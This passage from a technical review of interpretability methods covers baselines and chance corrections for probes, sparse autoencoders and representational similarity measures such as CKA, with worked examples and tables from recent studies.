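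*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution there is a lookup table that assigns the most frequent tag to unknown words. The control task can therefore be easier than the real one for reasons unrelated to the probe, which makes it hard to justify subtracting one accuracy from the other.

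*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. This number also accounts for the probe's complexity, so memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits even when it gives high accuracy. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not depend on choosing the probe's size carefully.

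Control tasks are still in use, and a well-designed one targets the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

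### Three probes against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combined untrained baselines with a Monte Carlo test in three experiments, each with 100 random networks.

In the sentiment experiment on film reviews described earlier, no layer of BERT was distinguishable from its untrained copies. The probes took the average of a sentence's activations as input. The experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so it could have missed a small effect of training. If a probe is right 80% of the time, for example, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

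For part of speech, one probe per layer predicted all tags from the activations for individual words in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers. Only these layers significantly outperformed the untrained copies, and by a much smaller margin than they outperformed a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

Earlier work had found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from language models, and had treated this as a sign of an internal model of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m and on random versions of it, which kept the trained embeddings but had random transformer blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone had an *R*² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained model's final layers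 scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions.

The comparison with random blocks is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the trained model encodes space beyond what its embeddings contain. Random blocks lose some of the information in the embeddings, so a trained layer could beat 0.38 just by passing the embeddings on intact. To show that the blocks added spatial information, the trained layers would also have to beat 0.45. The figure of 25 standard deviations is also a poor measure of the size of the improvement.

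A layer that scores no higher than the random networks may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that random layers preserve much of the part-of-speech information in the token embeddings, so the test measures only what training added to the score. Training may also change the source of a score without changing the score itself, as with ELMo's second layer.

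### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe can find only a variable that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of candidates. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the vector of activations for one token, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features for any given token. (A constant vector is usually added.) The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers then look for features that respond to something meaningful, ideally to a variable of the hypothesised algorithm.

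A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation. Researchers then give a model the explanation and passages with some tokens marked, and it judges whether the marks show where the feature is active. If it judges accurately, the feature gets a high explanation score. Many researchers have taken high scores as evidence that the SAE found something real in the network.

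Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had units, with 32 allowed to be active at a time. They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They used five versions of each Pythia model: the trained model, the untrained model, a re-randomised model, a re-randomised model that kept its trained embeddings, and a noise control that kept the trained weights but received the ever-changing random word vectors described earlier.

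In the largest model, the explanation scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. The noise control scored close to guessing, even though it had all the trained blocks and the random versions had none. The scores therefore depended on whether consistent word vectors entered the network, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to process them. The usual measures of how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

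Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ, and they looked for a simple way to measure this. Even in a random network, an SAE can devote a feature to a single word, and "the word *bank*" is an easy explanation to write and to test. They therefore measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share *p*ᵢ of a feature's total activation falls on token *i*, the token entropy is

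*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

A feature that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. This measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones.

| Version | Explanation score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Three random versions | Similar to trained in the largest model | Mostly low, with no comparable rise |
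| Noise control | Close to guessing | High throughout |

High entropy suggests that a feature is abstract only when the explanation score is also high, because a language model can then describe what the different words have in common. Entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control also has high entropy, and so would a feature that is active on many unrelated words. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure.

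Word-specific features may not be the only reason for the similar scores. Heap and colleagues also passed pretrained word vectors through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs, which were easier than the inputs to reconstruct from a few features. When the input was Gaussian noise, the outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely as when the input was built from sparse features. Finding a sparse description with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

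### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE's dictionary, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the network. If an SAE scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score does not depend on what the network learned. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one on a trained network, the score does not depend on the SAE having learned the right features, though the network may still contain them.

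They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, made from about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. They trained four kinds of SAE on these data, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these matched only 3 of the 3,200, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to happen in language models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in this case, so good reconstruction did not imply that an SAE had found the right features.

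Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with three baselines. The first kept every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained only the encoder. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third trained the decoder and activation thresholds but froze the encoder's weights at their random starting values, so each feature was triggered by a random pattern of activity.

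The table gives the results for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK. Probing is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best feature for a concept; guessing would give 0.50. Editing measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
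|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some of its features responded to words for kindness and other positive traits, and others to expressions about future events and deadlines.

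Korznikov and colleagues found that their baselines often score close to fully trained SAEs, so a good score does not show that an SAE has learned the right features. Their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers from two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per condition, the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

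The soft-frozen dictionary is also only partly random, because its directions can turn substantially towards features during training. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 with a given feature. A soft-frozen direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction is extremely unlikely to start close enough to reach an arbitrary feature exactly, but partial alignment may be enough for probing and editing. A stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with the feature, lowered the editing score only to 0.681.

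The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and it did much worse at editing, though its probing score of 0.692 is still impressive. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. The researcher then picks the best one, much as an uncorrected analysis of a brain scan picks out the few voxels that pass a threshold. Even this baseline is not wholly random, because its encoder is trained and, in the version shown here, its decoder directions were drawn to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations.

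### When random baselines do discriminate

Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that this reflects a difference between chess and language. Many concepts in language are tied to particular rare words, so a random network that preserves the words also preserves much of the concept. A chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand and need not be rare, so a random network does not preserve it in the same way.

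A 2023 study of one-layer transformers found that explanation scores distinguished trained from random networks. This is consistent with Heap and colleagues' results, in which random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Explanation scores can therefore be useful, but a researcher cannot assume that a check that worked on a small network will work on a larger one.

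Aggregate scores may also hide the features that matter most. Suppose that 95 of the 100 sampled features in a trained network respond to single words and score 0.90, while the other five track something abstract and score 0.80 because it is harder to describe. The average is 0.895, so a random network with 100 single-word features would look slightly better, at 0.90. Heap and colleagues accordingly claim only that the average score cannot show whether SAEs find more in trained networks.

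SAEs might also represent a concept with a group of features, so tests of single features would underrate them. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so a dictionary whose features work only in groups would not support that use. They also gave the probe the five best features for each concept. In the Gemma layer above, this raised the trained SAE's score to 0.849 and the best frozen baseline's to 0.797. Relative to guessing, the baseline still achieved about 85% of the trained SAE's improvement, slightly less than with one feature. The soft-frozen dictionary reached only 0.723, so its trained counterpart gained more from the larger group.

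## Similarity scores between unrelated representations

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to find particular variables. They use similarity measures to compare two whole representations, and so to test whether a layer has the geometry an algorithm predicts, or whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. But on some common measures, two unrelated representations can score above 0.9.

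### Six measures and what they ignore

Let *X* and *Y* be two representations of the same *n* inputs, with each unit's mean activation subtracted. ‖*X*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *X*. Each entry of *X*ᵀ*Y* is the dot product, over the inputs, of one unit's activations in *X* and one unit's activations in *Y*. The columns of *U* and *V* are orthonormal bases for the spaces spanned by the columns of *X* and *Y*, respectively.

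| Measure | Formula | Changes that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Rank correlation between the two tables of distances between inputs | Rotation, uniform rescaling, and anything else that keeps the distances in the same order |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖) | Rotation and uniform rescaling |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | ‖*V*ᵀ*U*‖² / *p*, where *p* is the smaller number of units | Any invertible linear map of either representation |
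| Regression of *X* on *Y* | ‖*V*ᵀ*X*‖² / ‖*X*‖² | Any invertible linear map of *Y*; rotation and uniform rescaling of *X* |
| Procrustes distance | Smallest value of ‖*X* − *YR*‖ over all rotations *R* | Rotation |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Average share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both | Anything that leaves each input with the same *k* neighbours |

Rotation here includes reflection. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, as long as it collapses none of them to zero. The table assumes that RSA uses Euclidean distance, but many researchers use one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, which a rotation can change.

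The equality task has four kinds of input, so it gives an example small enough to work out by hand. One hypothetical layer holds the left and right equalities as 1 for True and −1 for False. A second layer holds the same two variables, but with the left equality multiplied by three.

| Left, right | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| True, True | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| True, False | 1, −1 | 3, −1 |
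| False, True | −1, 1 | −3, 1 |
| False, False | −1, −1 | −3, −1 |

For CKA, the entries of *X*ᵀ*Y* are 12 and 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² is 144 + 16 = 160. The norm ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ is √(16 + 16) = 5.66, and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is √(1,296 + 16) = 36.2. The score is 160 / (5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78.

RSA compares the distances between inputs in the two layers. In the first layer, two inputs are 2 apart if they differ on one equality and 2.83 apart if they differ on both. In the second layer, they are 2 apart if they differ only on the right equality, 6 if only on the left, and 6.32 if on both. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.87. CCA and regression both give a perfect 1, because multiplying one column by three is an invertible linear map. Mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 2 also gives 1. The Procrustes distance is 4, where a perfect match would be 0.

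Whether these two layers "match" therefore depends on whether the size of a variable matters. One argument for ignoring size is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reply that training depends on the scale of a network's activations, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to develop similar large directions. They also prove that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map is useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because it then gives every representation of that width the same score, unless some of the inputs are redundant.

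### Chance is not zero

In the example above, there are only 24 ways to pair the four inputs of one layer with the four inputs of the other. CKA is 0.78 for eight of these pairings, 0.70 for another eight and 0.08 for the rest, so its average over all 24 is 0.52. A third of the pairings score as high as the correct one, so with four inputs, a CKA of 0.78 is no evidence that the two layers are related.

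The problem persists with many inputs if the layers are wide. To see why, it helps to write CKA in terms of inputs instead of units. Let *K* = *XX*ᵀ be the table of similarities between inputs in the first representation, and *L* = *YY*ᵀ the same table for the second. Then

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

Suppose that both representations have *d* units and consist of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

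- Each of the *n* diagonal entries compares an input with itself. It is a sum of *d* squares, so it is close to *d*.
- Each of the roughly *n*² other entries is a sum of *d* products that are as often negative as positive. It averages 0, and its square averages *d*.
- In the numerator, the diagonal contributes *n* × *d*². The other products cancel on average, because *K* and *L* are independent.
- In the denominator, each of the two sums is about *nd*² + *n*²*d*, or *nd*(*n* + *d*). The square root of their product is also *nd*(*n* + *d*).

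The score is therefore about *nd*² / (*nd*(*n* + *d*)), which simplifies to

chance CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

The formula gives 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs, and 0.95 for 200 inputs and 4,096 units. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 inputs and 8,192 units and got 0.976, as the formula predicts. They point out that 200 inputs is realistic, since one published method for detecting copied language models uses CKA on that many.

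This happens because, with many more units than inputs, random points all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so any two such sets have nearly the same shape. Procrustes distance is affected too, because one set can be rotated almost exactly onto the other.

A regression with *d* random predictors explains about *d*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in any target when it is fitted and scored on the same *n* inputs. With *n* − 1 or more predictors, the fit is perfect. The mean squared canonical correlation from CCA has the same chance level while *d* is below *n* − 1. Scoring a regression on held-out inputs avoids this inflation.

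Mutual nearest neighbours is much less affected. If two representations are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in one are effectively chosen at random from the other *n* − 1 inputs, so each has probability *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being among its *k* neighbours in the second. The expected score is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the number of units.

| Inputs | Units in each layer | Chance CKA | Chance regression score | Chance neighbour score (*k* = 10) |
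|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In simulations from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), RSA also stays near zero at every width. RSA leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix and uses only the order of the distances, so it isn't affected by the distances all being nearly equal.

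Real activations produce lower chance similarity than random numbers because their units are correlated. The derivation still holds if *d* is replaced by an effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the representation's principal directions. This equals *d* when all directions vary equally and 1 when a single direction carries all the variance. Tang and colleagues compared unrelated language models on 200 inputs and found an average CKA of 0.718, which fell to 0.646 after a correction for chance. That drop corresponds to roughly 50 effective dimensions, although the models have thousands of units per layer. Using the raw number of units in the formula therefore gives a worst case, and researchers need to estimate chance from their own data.

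### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

The chance score of CKA comes from the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. Let *K* and *L* now be computed from the activations without subtracting the means, with their diagonals set to zero, and let *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ be the sums of their *i*th rows. The numerator of CKA becomes

*h*(*K*, *L*) = [Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ + (Σ*k*ᵢ)(Σ*l*ᵢ) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2Σ*k*ᵢ*l*ᵢ / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

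and the denominator becomes √(*h*(*K*, *K*) × *h*(*L*, *L*)). The last two terms in the square brackets replace the subtraction of the means. The result is close to 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, debiasing reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much this matters for brain data, which usually have few inputs and many measurements. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain responses recorded by functional MRI for 720 images and by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. They ran each comparison on the real responses, the same responses in shuffled order, and random numbers.

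Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real functional MRI responses than for the shuffled ones, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled responses and the random numbers. It was small but positive for the real functional MRI responses, and it reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. It showed no similarity for MEG, which may be due to noise or to the way Murphy and colleagues processed the recordings.

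Differences in the size of brain areas make ordinary CKA especially misleading. The chance score for two representations of widths *d*₁ and *d*₂ is 1/√((1 + *n*/*d*₁)(1 + *n*/*d*₂)). In Murphy and colleagues' data, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If both areas and a network layer of 100,000 units contained only independent random numbers, the layer would score 0.76 with the visual cortex and 0.37 with the face area. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for evidence that the network resembles early vision.

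Murphy and colleagues also noticed that ordinary CKA scores shuffled brain responses differently from random numbers, and suggested that it detects a general structure typical of brain responses. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the order of the images preserves the correlations between voxels, so the shuffled data have fewer effective dimensions than random numbers and a different chance level.

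Debiasing corrects for having a limited number of inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that it does not correct for having recorded only some of the units, which makes the score too low. The denominator of CKA compares each system with itself, so it includes the comparison of each recorded unit with itself. With few units these terms are a large part of the total and inflate the denominator. When the two systems share no units, the numerator has no such terms. On average, debiased CKA is about

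true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/*d*₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/*d*₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the full populations, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the numbers of units recorded. Chun and colleagues simulated two populations of random linear units that received the same inputs, so that the true CKA was 1. With 300-dimensional inputs and 200 units from each population, the formula gives a debiased score of only 0.40.

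Their own estimator also leaves out comparisons of a unit with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain area of one animal into two groups, whose CKA should average 1. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low.

Chun and colleagues point out that debiased CKA is independent of the number of units only when the real similarity is zero, since any fraction of zero is zero. Murphy and colleagues had taken the zero scores for random data to mean that it is always independent. Debiasing is enough to avoid false positives, but debiased scores can't be used to rank brain areas with different numbers of electrodes. The problem mostly affects brain recordings, because researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, which leaves no larger population to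 estimate.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance can be completely unbiased when both inputs and units are samples. The paper also studies a related distance that has an unbiased estimator, but this distance depends on the overall size of the activations, which CKA ignores. The estimator's error shrinks roughly in line with 1/*n* plus one over the number of units in each system, so adding inputs without adding units eventually stops helping.

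### Calibrating a score by shuffling

The correction in debiased CKA had to be derived specifically for CKA, and most other measures have no such correction. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any similarity measure. It sets the new zero point at a baseline computed from the shuffled pairing described earlier.

1. Compute the similarity between *X* and *Y* with the inputs correctly paired.
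2. Shuffle the rows of *Y* and compute the similarity again. Repeat this at least 200 times to get the null scores.
3. Put the real score and the null scores in order and find the threshold τ that leaves at most 5% of them above it. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
4. Compute the *p*-value with the Monte Carlo formula given earlier, using the null scores in place of the random networks' scores.
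5. Rescale the score to (score − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to 0 if it is negative.

A perfect match still gets 1 after the rescaling, and anything within the normal range of chance gets 0.

Suppose two layers of 4,096 units share some of their signal, so that their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. For normally distributed activations, a derivation like the one above gives an expected score of (*d* + 0.25*n*) / (*d* + *n*). With 200 inputs this is 0.965, barely more than the 0.953 expected from unrelated layers. The threshold would be about 0.954, so the calibrated score is (0.965 − 0.954) / (1 − 0.954), or about 0.24, close to the 0.25 that unlimited inputs would give. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues' calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, as expected. Xiong and colleagues note that a zero point found by shuffling does not correct for having recorded only a sample of the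 units.

The shuffling procedure assumes that any input could be swapped with any other if the two representations were unrelated. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups, such as several photographs of the same object. The researcher then has to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups, for example by shuffling only within each group.

*Searching over layers.* Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks should correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs. If the chance scores of these pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be nearly three standard deviations above their mean, compared with about one for two networks with two layers each. The effect is smaller for real layers, which are correlated, but it still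 makes deeper networks look more alike.

The baseline has to include the search, as it does for the best layer of a random network. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new order to every layer of the second network, computes the scores for all 288 pairs and keeps the highest. These maxima are the null scores in the steps above. Using the same order for every layer preserves the correlations between layers, so the null search has as many effectively independent chances of producing a high score as the real one.

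Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not work. When Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial networks with 2 to 128 layers of unrelated random numbers, the highest separately calibrated score still rose with the number of layers, whereas scores from the calibrated search stayed level. The extra computation is modest because shuffling only reorders a table of similarities already computed. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

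### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' size and ability. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so chance similarity should rise too.

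Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibrated scores. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images with matching text, using the best-matching layers of each pair of models. The table shows how strongly the score correlates with the language model's ability before and after calibration. The Procrustes result, for which they converted the distance into a similarity score, covers only 48 of the 204 pairs.

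| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in the measures of overall geometry became much weaker, while the trend in the nearest-neighbour measures hardly changed. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so its trend presumably weakened because of the calibration for the search over layers. Comparisons between video models and language models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

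After calibration, the overall geometries of all 204 pairs of models remained significantly similar under both kinds of measure, most of them at the lowest *p*-value possible with 500 shuffles. Calibration weakened the claim that this similarity grows with ability, but did not refute it for every measure. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero, though the pairs are not independent because each model appears in many of them.

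Gröger and colleagues also claim that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from a version of CKA in which similarity falls off very steeply with distance. After calibration, this version showed no significant agreement for many pairs of models. Before calibration, its scores were close to 1, as one would expect if the fall-off was so steep that every input counted as similar only to itself. In that case, the measure could hardly have detected agreement about distances. With a more gradual fall-off, significant agreement appeared.

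### What a shuffled pairing cannot rule out

A calibrated score above zero rejects only the hypothesis that the two representations are unrelated, and untrained networks easily pass that test. When Tang and colleagues randomly re-initialised seven language models and gave them the same 200 questions, the debiased CKA between them still averaged 0.46.

One of Gröger and colleagues' simulations seems to contradict this. They passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They conclude that sharing inputs produces only the inflation due to width. But when Chun and colleagues gave the same random inputs to two sets of random units in their simulation, the true CKA was 1 and the debiased score was well above zero.

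The number of input dimensions may explain the difference. In Chun and colleagues' formula, the debiased score approaches zero only if the inputs vary along many more directions than the layer has units, so that each random layer captures a different small part of the input. Images and sentences usually vary mostly along far fewer directions, so random layers preserve much of the same geometry.

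## Similarity scores between trained and untrained networks

Two untrained networks that receive the same inputs have similar representations, because random layers preserve much of the inputs' geometry. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to all the weights of ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA similarity score of 0.99. The trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored 0.95. With so few images, chance similarity probably contributes to both scores, but it can't explain why the random pair scored higher.

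### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues treat the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. To correct for this, they subtract the inputs' table of similarities from each layer's table. Let *K* be the table for a layer and *K*⁰ the table for the raw inputs, such as image pixels.

1. Find the multiple of *K*⁰ that fits *K* best. By ordinary regression this is α = Σ*K*⁰ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*K*⁰ᵢⱼ)².
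2. Replace *K* with the residual *K* − α*K*⁰.
3. Do the same for the other layer, with its own α.
4. Compute the similarity score from the two residual tables. For CKA, first remove any negative eigenvalues, which a genuine table of similarities cannot have. For RSA, use tables of distances throughout.

The simplified equality task illustrates the effect of subtracting the input table. Each object is coded as 1 or −1, so the left equality is the product of *a* and *b*, and the right equality is the product of *c* and *d*. Over the 16 inputs, the four objects and the two equalities are all uncorrelated. If one layer holds the four objects and the left equality, and another holds the four objects and the right equality, their CKA is 0.80, although they compute different equalities. Subtracting the input table leaves only the left equality in one layer and only the right equality in the other,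 so the score falls to 0. If both layers had held the left equality, the score would have been 1 before and after the subtraction.

In the ResNet example, the correction reduced the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. Cui and colleagues then ran a larger test, comparing each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet network and counting how many of the 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding large noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. The table gives the percentage of trained pairs that passed.

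| Block of the network | CKA, against noise | CKA, against shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, against noise | Corrected CKA, against shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction makes a large difference in the third and fourth blocks and almost none after that. Perhaps the networks do differ in the later blocks, since one had learned to sort images into ImageNet's categories and the others into only ten. But random networks may also share structure that the correction misses.

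Untrained networks can share similarity structure that remains after correcting for the similarity of the inputs, because the correction removes only what is proportional to it. Cui and colleagues checked this assumption of proportionality on a trained ResNet-18 and found that adding squares and higher powers of the input similarity hardly improved the fit, except slightly in deep layers. In a very wide random layer of ReLU units, however, the similarity between two inputs of equal length is not proportional to the input similarity. It depends only on the angle θ between the inputs, and is proportional to sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ. Any two such layers therefore have the same table of similarities and the same residuals, so their CKA is 1 both before and after the correction.

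For the 16 inputs of the equality task, the formula attributes 19.6% of such a layer's variance to each of the four objects, 3.6% to each of the six possible equalities between two objects, and 0.4% to the final answer. The three-step algorithm predicts a geometry in which only the left and right equalities matter. The untrained layer's CKA with this prediction is 0.13 before the correction and 0.58 after it, while shuffled inputs average 0.24 in both cases. The score rises because removing the objects leaves mostly the six equalities, two of which the algorithm uses. Since the correction makes an untrained network look much more like the algorithm, a corrected score needs an untrained baseline as much as an uncorrected one does.

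The correction can also remove evidence for the hypothesised algorithm. One of the rival algorithms for the equality task carries the identity of the first object forward and makes the comparisons at the end. A layer that did this would have to preserve part of the input's geometry, and subtracting the input table would remove that part. Whether input similarity is a confounder or part of the claim therefore depends on the hypothesised algorithm.

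### Two different comparisons with untrained networks

An older result seems to contradict the high scores between random networks. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten trained on CIFAR-100, and untrained networks. The two trained groups had similar early layers, but their similarity to the untrained networks was much lower. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that these shared representations require training.

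The findings are compatible because Cui and colleagues compared random networks with each other. A low score between a trained and an untrained network is evidence that training changed the representation. It does not show whether training made networks more alike, because untrained networks may be just as similar to one another while sharing a different representation. Testing that requires comparing untrained networks with each other.

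Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in a study of 162 trained vision models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the layer before the output, then approximated the resulting table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red things. They then paired the 50 dimensions of one model one to one with the 50 of another to maximise the total agreement. They corrected each dimension's agreement for chance by shuffling the photographs, using the same kind of threshold and rescaling as Gröger and colleagues. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement across all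 the other models.

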